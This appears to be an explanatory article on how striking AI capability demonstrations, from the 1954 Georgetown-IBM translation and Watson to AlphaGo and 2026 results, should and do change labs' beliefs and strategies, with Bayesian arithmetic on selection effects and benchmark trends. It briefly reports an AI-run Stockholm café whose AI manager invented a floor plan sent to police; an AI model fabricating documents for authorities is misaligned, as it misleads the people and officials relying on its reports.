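# How single striking capability demonstrations change what AI labs believe and do

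## What a capability demonstration is and how much it can prove

A capability demonstration is a single visible result that someone presents as showing what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. It may be a game against a champion, a score in a scientific contest, the launch of a chatbot or the proof of a theorem. Such results have repeatedly changed what AI laboratories believed and where they put their people and money. Whether they should have done so depends partly on how much one result can prove, which is usually less than the people watching think and sometimes almost nothing.

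On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude, and independent mathematicians confirmed it by computer the next day (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Within a week, traders on a prediction market had moved the price from 5% to more than 50% on a bet that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028. P versus NP asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, called the jump an overreaction but also thought 5% had been too low.

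On 23 November, the same week as the Riemann proof, Anthropic and its rival OpenAI each released a proof of an algebraic relative of the P versus NP conjecture, which specialists have regarded as a warm-up for P versus NP itself since the late 1970s. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) responded by going from 95% to 96% confident that P and NP differ. The market had moved by forty-five points or more, but its traders were pricing how soon a proof would arrive, while Aaronson was judging which answer is true. The same events can be strong evidence about one claim and almost none about a closely related one, so the claim needs to be stated exactly.

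### What a single success can support

A capability demonstration is at least an existence proof, meaning that one verified success shows that something can happen at least once. People usually also want to know how often the system would succeed again, how much each success costs, whether the skill carries over to other work, and whether progress has sped up. Each of these questions requires evidence beyond the original success.

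Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, handed nearly all of the management of a Stockholm café to an AI system. The podcast host Wiblin recounted the experiment in July 2026 in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can do). The system hired two baristas, found an electricity supplier and applied to the police for outdoor seating. Customers could walk in and buy coffee, so the experiment proved that an AI system can do most of the work of managing a café. It did not do that work reliably. On some days it missed the ordering deadline and the café had no coffee or food, and it invented the floor plan that it sent to the police. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months, although most new cafés with human owners fail too. A second AI-managed business, a shop in San Francisco,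 also stays open and also loses money, which is slight evidence about how far the café's results generalize. The experiment can't show how fast AI managers are improving, because nobody had run an AI café a year earlier to compare it with.

A single success does not show whether a model can complete a task every time or only sometimes. Wiblin passes on a rule of thumb from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. If a model succeeds half the time overall on a set of tasks, it will complete about a third of them on every attempt, a third on some attempts, and a third never. Running the same task again would help distinguish the first two groups, but to learn about the tasks the model never completes, the tester has to try other problems of the same kind.

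Faster progress is the hardest claim to establish from one result, because a one-time jump and a lasting increase in the rate of progress look the same on the day of release. When Anthropic introduced its model Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, the company's internal capability index showed about six months of progress in three months. If that pace had continued, AGI forecasts would have needed serious revision. But over the next two months, progress seems to have returned to its earlier rate. Wiblin suspects that Mythos was just a much larger model than its predecessors, trained sooner than past scaling would have predicted, and that similar jumps will follow whenever a company trains a new largest model from scratch. As Wiblin says, this is a guess based on two data points two months apart, and nobody could have made it at launch.

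### The arithmetic of one success

Bayes' rule gives the standard account of how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the result is if one hypothesis is true than if the rival hypothesis is true. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds of the two hypotheses unchanged. The ratio does not depend on how impressive the result looks.

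Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that a laboratory's new model is strong, meaning that it solves 20% of hard problems, and a 90% chance that it is weak, meaning that it solves 1%. The laboratory names one hard problem in advance, runs the model once and gets a correct solution. A strong model is 20 times as likely as a weak one to do this, so the likelihood ratio is 20 and the odds that the model is strong rise from 1:9 to 20:9. This single result therefore justifies raising the outsider's estimate from 10% to about 69%.

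Now suppose the laboratory quietly tried 300 problems and announced only a success. The outsider has learned that the model solved at least one problem out of 300. For a strong model that was practically certain. For a weak model the chance of failing on all 300 is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, about 5%, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1 ÷ 0.95, or 1.05, so the outsider's 10% should rise to 10.5%. The same correct solution now provides almost no evidence about the model.

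| Problems tried | Chance that a strong model solves at least one | Chance that a weak model solves at least one | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% | 20 |
| 10 | 89% | 10% | 9.3 |
| 50 | nearly 100% | 39% | 2.5 |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 63% | 1.6 |
| 300 | nearly 100% | 95% | 1.05 |

This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when only some attempts or results, usually the successes, become known. The calculation assumes that the problems are equally hard and independent of one another. Real problems are not, so the exact ratios don't carry over to real cases, but the direction of the effect does. The effect also applies to a single named problem if the laboratory can run the model on it repeatedly until something works.

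Publishing the failures can reverse the conclusion an outsider should draw. A single success, seen alone, favors the strong model over the weak one by 20 to 1. But if the laboratory reports that it was the only success in 300 attempts, the outsider should be almost certain that the model is weak, because a strong model would have succeeded about 60 times and a weak one about three.

Fixing the target beforehand protects against this. In a blind assessment, the organisers also withhold the answers from contestants and have independent assessors do the scoring. Sometimes the audience, rather than the laboratory, fixes the target. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, made this argument about the Riemann hypothesis. After earlier results, one could still ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to suit it, but people had been naming the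 Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign for decades. The argument is good, but the evidence is weaker if observers would have treated a proof of any of seven famous conjectures as the same sign. In the example above, that would lower the likelihood ratio from 20 to about 12.

A large number of successes is a different sort of evidence from a single one. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) recounts that six weeks before the Riemann announcement, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once, each solving a well-known open problem. Readers cannot work out the success rate without knowing the number of attempts. 722 solutions would take about 3,600 attempts at the strong model's success rate of 20%, and about 72,000 at the weak model's 1%. The problems are solved either way, which matters more for many purposes, including mathematics.

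### Why the surprises should not all point the same way

Bayes' rule also requires that the beliefs a person might hold after seeing the evidence, weighted by their chances, average out to the belief they hold beforehand. The earlier outsider, who puts 10% on the strong model, is waiting for the laboratory to try its one named problem. The chance of a success is 2.9% (a tenth of 20% plus nine tenths of 1%). A success would raise the outsider's belief in the strong model to 69%, and a failure would lower it to 8.2%. Weighted by their chances, these two figures average 10%, the outsider's starting belief.

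In general, a rational person's expected future belief equals their present one, because anyone who expected to be more convinced tomorrow, on average, would already have reason to be more convinced today. The philosopher Carlsmith, in an essay written after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4, explains that this rule still allows predicting the direction of a change, a point people often misread. The outsider above can be 97% sure that confidence in the strong model is about to fall a little, because the small chance of a large rise balances the likely fall.

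A demonstration that fails to happen is also evidence. If a striking success would have changed someone's view a lot, its absence should shift that view somewhat in the other direction. People easily forget this because a missing result makes no headlines. There had been decent arguments that 2025 would bring very fast progress, perhaps models that could complete eight-hour software tasks half the time by August. Progress was somewhat faster than the historical rate, but there was no very large jump. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) counts the missing jump as evidence along with the gains.

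The rule also limits how likely a large increase in someone's probability can be. Carlsmith says nobody should think there is more than a one-in-x chance that their probability for something will later grow x-fold. If someone at 1% saw a 20% chance of ending up at 10%, that possibility alone would contribute 2% to the average of their possible future probabilities, which has to equal 1%. So a person at 1% should be at least 90% sure of never reaching 10%. Many people who hold low probabilities about AI would hesitate to say they are that sure.

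What, then, follows when someone is surprised again and again in the same direction? One surprise is no fault. But consider a forecaster with good calibration, meaning that confidence matches how often the forecasts come true. Reality should beat that forecaster's median guess half the time. If each forecast comes after the last one has resolved, five overshoots in a row have a chance of one in 32, about 3%. A run like that is itself evidence, and what it counts against is the forecaster's method. (Ten forecasts that all fall to the same new model are closer to one surprise than to ten.)

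*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a repeated forecasting error. In January 2026, the best model could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a human engineer roughly five hours. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March, a model released only two and a half months after the previous leader had an estimate of about 12 hours, and Cotra judged the January forecast much too conservative. After a second or third such miss, it makes sense for forecasters to correct for their tendency to underestimate as well as update to the newest result, since otherwise they could make the same error again.

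Carlsmith recalls explicitly believing that language models would improve fast, yet reacting to each new system as though it were news, because some less articulate part of the mind had not absorbed the belief. The essay's remedy is to ask in advance what one would think on actually seeing the result. Carlsmith had once estimated a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced systems would exist by then. Together, these estimates implied about 92% confidence of safety even if such systems existed. Carlsmith expected to feel much less confident than that once they did, so the 5% had to be too low.

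One exception is that someone who thinks powerful AI is likely and disaster unlikely may reasonably expect to grow more worried for a while. For example, a boat might have an 80% chance of meeting a waterfall, and any waterfall a 10% chance of being deadly, so the risk of death is 8%. If a sign that would have ruled out the waterfall fails to appear, the risk rises to 10%, and the passengers could have predicted that it would probably rise. But the predictable rise is only two percentage points. A passenger whose estimate jumps to 50% has either seen something new or had not believed the 80%.

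### How far ahead of the trend

To call a result surprising is to compare it with an expectation, and the simplest expectation is that the recent past will continue. The usual measure converts the surprise into time:

time ahead of trend = (score − score that the trend predicted) ÷ slope of the trend

Suppose an index of AI capability has been rising by 12 points a year and the trend predicts 150 for this month. A new model that scores 156 is 6 points above the trend, which puts it six months ahead. For quantities that grow by doubling, analysts take logarithms first and count doublings. If the doubling time is four months, a score of twice the predicted value is four months ahead.

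The research group AI Impacts used this method to look for sudden leaps across the history of technology. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a measure that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by two units a year. The trend predicts 610 now, but a new invention reaches 800, which is 190 units above the trend, or 95 years ahead of it. Because the method subtracts the elapsed time, it counts no leap if a field stands still for a century and then makes a century's worth of progress overnight, since the result has only caught up with the trend. A laboratory that stays silent for a year and then releases a year's improvement all at once can make much the same impression on its audience, but the method would also count no leap there.

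The size of a leap depends on the trend line it is measured against. In the index example, an analyst who fitted the trend only to the last, faster year might get a slope of 18 points a year and a prediction of 153. The same score of 156 would then be two months ahead instead of six. AI Impacts handled this mostly by judgement. Its researchers started a new, steeper trend only after two leaps in a row. They reserved the word "robust" for clear departures from a well-established pattern, since a point that misses a line through sparse or erratic data is not surprising. They also warned that their collection could not show how common leaps are because they had gone looking for dramatic cases, a bias that any list of famous AI demonstrations shares.

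### Indices, time horizons and forecasts

The natural way to check a single result is to compare it with aggregate evidence from many results, such as benchmark indices, long-run trends and sets of forecasts. A benchmark is a standard set of test problems. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when strong systems all score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) exists to get round this. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, so that it can compare models that never sat the same tests; the number of benchmarks stood at 41 in mid-2026. The statistics come from educational testing. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and relates them by

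expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope sets how quickly scores rise with capability around that point. Epoch AI fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from published scores, and reports a 90% interval for each model. It set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so the units are arbitrary and only differences on the scale are meaningful.

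A comparison from Epoch AI shows why such an index is useful. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, are equally difficult on this scale, but their scores rise at different rates as models improve. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, and from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. The same improvement looks more than twice as large on ARC-AGI as on WeirdML, so a company that chooses which benchmark to headline has some control over how large its progress appears.

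The ECI's main limit for studying demonstrations is that it measures broad ability. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised system may score low despite being very capable in its own field, so a program that does one astonishing thing could have no effect on the index.

METR's time horizon has more intuitive units. METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human working time. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. A horizon of five hours means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take people five hours, not that it can work unattended for five hours. Wiblin says horizons doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and every four months after that.

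METR's time horizon trend is much more robust than any single point on it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Cotra's 12-hour model had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had too few long tasks left to test it on. That interval covers more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress at the recent pace, so it is too wide to show that the model was three months ahead of trend.

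A tenfold increase in how long a task takes humans does not always add the same difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 systems and found that difficulty barely rose between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. In one of the new exercises, models had to design evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue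 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Forecasts pool people's judgements rather than test scores, so they can cover things that nobody has yet built a test for, but many of them are out of date. Just before the Riemann announcement, the forecasting site Metaculus forecast the proof for 2035, and in July its forecast had been in the 2040s. Mowshowitz cautions against treating these dates as what forecasters really expected at the time, because many enter a number and never update it. They probably expected the proof somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near as early as 2026. When a demonstration comes nine years earlier than a public forecast, some of the gap may therefore reflect outdated entries rather than surprise.

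### Changing a belief and changing a plan

An organisation may react to a demonstration with a belief update, which is a change in how probable someone thinks a claim about AI is, or with a strategic reaction, which is a change in what the organisation does. A strategic reaction may be sensible even if beliefs about AI capability hardly change.

A company might be 95% sure it could build a good chatbot, but releasing one would risk embarrassment that it values at $5 million. While no competitor sells a chatbot, waiting costs nothing, so the company waits. Then a rival launches one, and the company stands to lose customers worth $8 million if it holds back. It should now release its own, even though its engineers have learned nothing new about what chatbots can do and its confidence is still 95%. Investors can add to the pressure to release by asking why the company has no answer to its rival,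 and so can recruits, who may prefer to join whichever company seems to be winning. In a 2023 essay, Carlsmith mentions Google's "Code Red" over AI and the declaration by Microsoft's chief executive that a race had begun. Neither step alone shows what either company's researchers had come to believe.

This kind of pressure follows public mood, which can diverge from measured progress. Wiblin observes that GPT-5 was in line with the existing capabilities trend in 2025, yet the public considered it a massive flop. In October of that year, the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, as slop. Two months later he was writing about a powerful alien tool and an earthquake in the profession. New coding models had come out in between, so he had some reason to react, but progress on the ECI had been fairly steady and rapid since September 2024. Even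 if a lab's own researchers had expected all of these results, the lab would still have had to deal with customers and backers who had not.

A change in what a lab believes should show up in its internal forecasts, research priorities and safety plans, which customers never see, while a strategic reaction shows up in launch dates, prices and hiring. A private demonstration of a new system can change the minds of the few people who see it without affecting the market. A popular product built on familiar technology can affect the market without changing beliefs about AI. Most episodes involve both kinds of reaction, and a company may be right to rush out a product but wrong about what its rival's success implies for the future of AI.

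## IBM's translation and quiz-show demonstrations, 1954 and 2011

In 1954 and 2011, IBM showed the public a computer that handled human language better than most people had thought possible. Both machines really did what the audience saw, but their backers later mistook success on one carefully bounded task for a sign that a much larger one was nearly done.

### Six rules and sixty sentences

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards, and an IBM 701 computer printed each one in English within seconds, including "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." The idea came from Léon Dostert, who had set up the simultaneous interpretation at the Nuremberg trials and now ran Georgetown University's language institute. Earlier work on machine translation had been almost entirely theoretical, so the demonstration showed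 that it was possible in practice. The New York Times covered it on the front page, where Plumb (1954), in *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, saw no foreseeable limit to the number of words the device could store.

The program had a dictionary of about 250 Russian words, stems and endings. Each entry had at most two English equivalents and up to three numerical codes. Six rules governed how the computer used the codes. It checked a neighboring entry for another code, chose the first or second English equivalent accordingly, and kept or reversed the word order.

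*The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) describes how the program correctly translates the Russian word *ugla* as "of angle". The program splits the word into the stem *ugl-*, which the dictionary translates as either "coal" or "angle", and the ending *-a*. A code on the stem sends the program to the ending, where the number 222 is the instruction to take the second translation, "angle". A code on the ending then sends it back to look for the number 23. Because that number is absent, the program translates the ending as "of" and puts it before the noun.

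In the 1954 demonstration, the developers knew every sentence in advance and wrote the dictionary to fit. Most of the sixty or so sentences described chemical processes in a few fixed patterns, such as "They produce starch out of potatoes". A longer word list would have let the program translate more sentences of the same shape. The sentences on general topics, which reporters much preferred, depended on codes that worked for little else. For example, the verb *yavlyayetsya* could be translated as "appears" or "constitutes", and the program chose between them using a code attached to the preceding word. The name Vladimir carried the code for "appears" because, in the sample, Vladimir appears for work late in the morning. If someone had typed in the Russian for "Vladimir is an important factor", the same code would have produced "Vladimir appears an important factor". Hutchins, in *The first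 public demonstration of machine translation*, adds that the sample had no questions, no negatives and no sentences with more than one clause.

Success on this closed set of sentences did not predict success on open text. In a closed set, the developers can check every word against every neighbor it will ever have. Dostert told reporters that 100 rules would be enough to govern 20,000 words. But a dictionary of 250 entries allows 62,500 ordered pairs of neighbors, and one of 20,000 allows 400 million. Most of those pairs never occur or cause no difficulty, but the demonstration did not show how many would cause problems.

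### The promises and the money

In IBM's press release for the event, *701 Translator* (1954), Dostert predicted that computers might be translating important subject areas in several languages within five years, perhaps three. Cuthbert Hurd, who headed IBM's side of the project, expected a special-purpose translating machine on the same schedule. The experiment's small scale was no secret. Dostert called it a "Kitty Hawk", after the site of the Wright brothers' first flights, and said that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English one out at the other. Reporters mentioned the 250-word vocabulary but seem to have assumed that the system just needed more words.

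Other translation researchers disliked seeing research announced through newspapers, and they thought the developers were passing off stored sentences as translations. Hutchins considers the second criticism true of the general sentences but only partly true of the chemistry ones. Dostert also wanted the demonstration to attract funds, and it did, but Georgetown got no official support until June 1956. By then the Soviet Union had its own translation project, which reports of the New York event had helped inspire, and the rivalry seems to have made American funders more willing to provide money.

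The first Georgetown grant was $100,000, of which the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) supplied $65,000 through the National Science Foundation. According to the accounts in ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966), Georgetown eventually received about $1.7 million, more than 90% of it from the CIA. The US government spent about $20 million on machine translation and related research by 1965, more than it was paying for a year of actual translation. The demonstration was only partly responsible for this spending, since researchers had already held a conference on machine translation in 1952 and expected government money. The new Georgetown team studied the demonstration's coding scheme for a few months and then abandoned it, so the money went to methods that nobody had demonstrated.

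The National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) in 1964 to advise the funding agencies, with John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories as chairman. The committee concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that none was in immediate prospect. When the Georgetown project tried to produce useful output in 1962, people had to correct it by hand, which made the process slightly slower and more expensive than ordinary human translation. In one study, people who read uncorrected machine translations of physics texts were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. One sample, from what was essentially the Georgetown system, called guinea pigs "maritime piglets". The committee also found no shortage of human translators, so even a much better machine would not have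 met a government need.

ALPAC printed that sample just before eleven sentences from the 1954 system, remarked that the older output was more readable, and called such early results "deceptively encouraging". The early results were deceptive, but Hutchins has a good objection to the comparison. The 1954 program was given only sentences chosen to suit it, so its clean output was no standard for systems that had to translate real articles. The demonstration misled optimists in the 1950s and later made their successors look worse than they were.

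Support for the field shrank. Nelson (1967), reporting for *Science*, found translation projects at only a few American institutions, including Georgetown and the CIA. ALPAC was right about the near term but less right about where progress would come from. It put its hopes in deeper linguistic theory, whereas the methods that later worked relied on statistics from large collections of text.

### The common task method

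Pierce was just as critical of speech recognition. In a 1969 letter titled *Whither Speech Recognition?*, he complained that people in the field behaved like mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers rather than scientists. He said they built a system, showed that it worked on something, and moved on, without anyone learning anything reliable from it. His criticism left funders with the problem of how to pay for the research without paying for showmanship.

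Mark Liberman, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania, credits the answer, which came to be known as the common task method, to Charles Wayne, who managed speech research in the 1980s at DARPA, the US defense research agency. The funder defines one task, gives every team the same data to develop their systems on, and holds back a separate test set. Every team then runs its system on the test set, and a neutral body, usually the US standards agency, scores the results with a metric fixed beforehand. Afterward, the teams meet and explain to one another how their systems work.

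For speech recognition the metric was usually the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

If a system transcribes a 200-word passage with twelve words wrong, five missing and three added, its error rate is 20 ÷ 200, or 10%.

The 1954 program would have failed a test on hidden data, because its developers could not have written a code for Vladimir without knowing that Vladimir was coming. A hidden test set also makes failures visible, because every team has to submit answers for the whole set rather than the items it likes. Organisers in protein science arrived at a similar form of blind assessment. By Liberman's account, many researchers hated the tests at first and compared them to being back in first grade. But the tests gave sponsors a number they could follow from year to year, and they let teams copy whatever was working.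 In *Fred Jelinek*, an obituary of a pioneer of statistical speech recognition, Liberman writes that competitive evaluation of algorithms has become the standard way of doing research well beyond speech.

A hidden test set shows only roughly how well a system handles new examples of the same task. Speech systems in everyday use, for example, typically did two to four times worse than in the official evaluations. A hidden test set also can't show how a system will do on a different task.

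### What Watson's win tested

Watson was a question-answering system that IBM had been building since 2007. Over three evenings in February 2011, it played the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* against Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the show's most successful contestants. Watson finished with $77,147, Jennings with $24,000 and Rutter with $21,600.

Watson's 2011 quiz-show demonstration was much better evidence than the 1954 demonstration because its developers had not seen the clues and the show's ordinary rules determined the scoring. Watson received each clue as text, searched a large stored library without using the internet, generated many candidate answers, and scored each in many ways. It then combined the scores to estimate how likely its best answer was to be right.

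That confidence estimate was central, because a wrong answer on *Jeopardy!* costs as much as a right one earns. For a clue worth *v* dollars and an answer with probability *p* of being right, a player who buzzes in can expect to gain

*pv* − (1 − *p*)*v* = (2*p* − 1)*v*.

Leaving aside tactics, the better choice is therefore to answer when *p* is above one half and to stay silent otherwise. IBM's team, led by David Ferrucci, studied past games and found that winners typically answered between 40% and 50% of the clues and got 85% to 95% of those right. Watson needed a broad store of information and a way to determine which clues to skip.

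Watson's margin of victory came partly from its speed on the buzzer. Contestants may not press the button until the host has finished reading the clue. Watson got an electronic signal at that moment and triggered a mechanical device that pressed the button quickly and consistently, while Jennings and Rutter had to react to a light or guess the timing. When all three players know the answer, the fastest one gets the money, so the final scores exaggerate how much more Watson knew.

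Nearly all the questions also had one short answer that somebody had already written down. IBM's researchers found that about 95% of the answers in a sample of past clues were titles of Wikipedia articles. The match included no clues with sound or pictures, and nobody asked Watson to explain an answer or reconcile two sources that disagreed. Watson answered "Toronto" to a clue about US cities at the end of the first game, when every player has to answer. Its confidence score for that answer was low and it had bet only $947, so it lost little.

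### From quiz clues to cancer patients

The day after the last broadcast, IBM announced that it would take Watson into medicine with the speech-technology company Nuance, and that it expected the first products in 18 to 24 months. The idea was plausible, because doctors can't read all the relevant research and Watson could search a library of documents and rank possible answers.

Recommending cancer treatment differs from answering *Jeopardy!* clues in several ways. The facts about a patient are scattered through notes full of abbreviations and gaps, and somebody has to work out what the question is before anyone can answer it. Specialists often disagree about the best treatment, and it may take years to learn who was right. IBM could train Watson on a huge archive of old *Jeopardy!* clues with known answers, but oncology had nothing comparable. Watson could also stay silent on the show when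 its confidence was low, whereas a doctor whose patient needs treatment can't wait for an easier case, and a bad recommendation can do far more harm than a good one does good. The match was evidence that Watson could retrieve facts and judge its own confidence in them. IBM and its customers took it as evidence of something close to clinical judgement, which the match had never tested.

The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston began working with IBM in 2012 on a system that would advise doctors, starting with leukemia. By the time auditors from the University of Texas System reviewed the project in 2016, it had cost $62.1 million, including $39.2 million paid to IBM, and the hospital had not put the system into clinical use. The system also did not work with the hospital's new electronic records. The auditors mostly criticised contracting and oversight, and expressly gave no opinion on the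 science. The project's failure is therefore weaker evidence about Watson's abilities than people often suppose, though it does show that much of the job involved things a quiz could not test.

A separate product, Watson for Oncology, did reach hospitals in several countries. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained it largely on invented patients, so it learned that hospital's preferences rather than which treatments had produced the best results. In 2018 the health news outlet STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations. The examples came from test cases, and the reporting did not establish that any patient was harmed.

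IBM meanwhile put $1 billion into a new Watson business unit in 2014. In 2015 it bought two health-data companies, Explorys and Phytel, for undisclosed sums, and the medical-imaging company Merge Healthcare for $1 billion. In 2016 it bought Truven Health Analytics for $2.6 billion. The acquisitions gave IBM customers and large stores of the medical data Watson lacked. They were also a strategic response to the value of the Watson brand, and IBM could make them without its engineers believing that Watson could already reason about patients.

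In January 2022, IBM agreed to sell most of these health-data businesses to the investment firm Francisco Partners for an undisclosed price, which press reports put at a little over $1 billion. IBM had paid $3.6 billion for Merge and Truven alone. The difference is only a rough measure of IBM's loss, because the businesses had earned revenue in the meantime and IBM did not sell everything it had built around them. Francisco Partners renamed the company Merative and dropped the Watson name.

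## Image recognition, Go and Dota 2, 2012 to 2019

The result of the 2012 ImageNet competition changed the field. Programs had to sort photographs from a hidden test set into 1,000 categories, with five guesses for each photograph. A program's top-5 error was the share of photographs for which all five guesses were wrong. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting millions of numerical weights. Their network, now called AlexNet, had a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up.

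The winning error was about 28% in 2010 and 26% in 2011. At that rate of decline it would have reached about 23% in 2012, so AlexNet was about eight points better than expected, or between three and four years ahead of trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) similarly found no leap of more than ten years, whether it used the error rate, its logarithm or its inverse. But two earlier contests are too few to establish a reliable trend, and the runner-up is a better comparison. It had the same training images and deadline as AlexNet and did no better than the 2011 winner, which suggests that the older methods had stalled when AlexNet's different method cut the error by two fifths.

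The three researchers formed a company with no products, DNNresearch, and auctioned it. Google bought it in March 2013, reportedly for $44 million, after bids from Baidu, Microsoft and the young London company DeepMind. The Toronto group had published its method, so Google was mostly paying for the few people who knew how to make it work.

In December 2013, DeepMind researchers described a program that learned to play seven Atari video games from the screen image and the score. It beat earlier programs at six of the games and a human expert at three. The same design worked for all seven, but the program had to learn each game separately. The next month Google bought DeepMind, reportedly for more than $500 million. Atari scores then rose very quickly, for reasons that are hard to separate. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage reported in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018) that the best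 median score across Atari games had reached 434 by the end of 2017, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a professional games tester scores 100. But the top system used far more computing power than its predecessors. The best score on roughly the same resources as the year before was 223.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory. A player has about 250 legal moves at each turn, against about 35 in chess, and a game lasts about 150 turns, so no computer can examine every continuation. It is also hard to write a rule for judging who is ahead in the middle of a game. DeepMind's program AlphaGo used one neural network to reduce the number of moves it considered and another to judge positions without playing them out to the end. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and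 tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the design.

The policy network takes a board position and gives each legal move a probability. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions from games on an internet Go server until it could predict the human player's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier program. DeepMind then trained a copy of the network to win more often by having it play against older versions of itself. The copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games.

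The value network estimates who will win from a given position. When the team first trained it on complete human games, it memorised them, because successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same result. So the team had the improved policy network play 30 million games against itself and took only one position from each.

A tree search combines the two networks. AlphaGo explores possible continuations thousands of times before each move, and at each step of each exploration it follows the move with the highest total of

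average result so far + bonus, where the bonus is proportional to *P* ÷ (1 + *N*).

Here *P* is the probability from the policy network and *N* is the number of times the search has tried the move. A move with a probability of 40% starts with a bonus 40 times as large as that of a 1% move. After 39 tries, its bonus has shrunk to that of an untried 1% move. When the search reaches a new position, it averages the value network's estimate with the result of one fast simulated game. AlphaGo then plays the move it has explored most often.

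### The matches with Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

In October 2015, AlphaGo won all five formal games against Fan Hui, a professional who had won the previous three European championships. Fan won two of five informal games, which were played with less thinking time and, by prior agreement, did not count toward the match. No program had beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap before. DeepMind kept the result private until January 2016. In the Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (2016), one researcher called AlphaGo a more significant advance in machine learning than IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, but noted that Deep Blue had beaten the best player in the world, which AlphaGo had not yet done.

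DeepMind then challenged Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. Lee expected to win 5–0 or 4–1. Brundage, who had extrapolated from the relationship between AlphaGo's hardware and its strength, gave the program a 65% chance of winning. AlphaGo won the match 4–1 in March 2016.

AlphaGo's most famous move was the 37th of the second game, a stone placed so oddly that commentators took it for a mistake. Its policy network had put the chance of a human playing the move at about one in 10,000. This gave the move only a tiny bonus in the search, so the search must have found enough good continuations to make up for it. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis says in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo. He recalls knowing as soon as the match was won that the technology was ready for scientific problems,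 and DeepMind turned to predicting protein structures.

A player exactly as good as the opponent will win at least four games out of five about 19% of the time, so the score alone did not prove that AlphaGo was better than Lee. Later results soon removed that doubt. Around the start of 2017, a later version called AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals, and in May it beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, 3–0.

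### Whether AlphaGo was a decade early

On the day DeepMind announced the win over Fan Hui, Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook that it was at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go. Yudkowsky argued that this win, unlike Deep Blue's, was a sign that powerful AI might be close, because it suggested that fairly simple learning algorithms were beginning to capture something basic about how human intelligence works. Yudkowsky attributed the ten-year figure to the AlphaGo team, but Silver and colleagues had written that people had thought the feat was at least a decade away. That is a claim about expectations, and the trend itself could have pointed to an earlier date.

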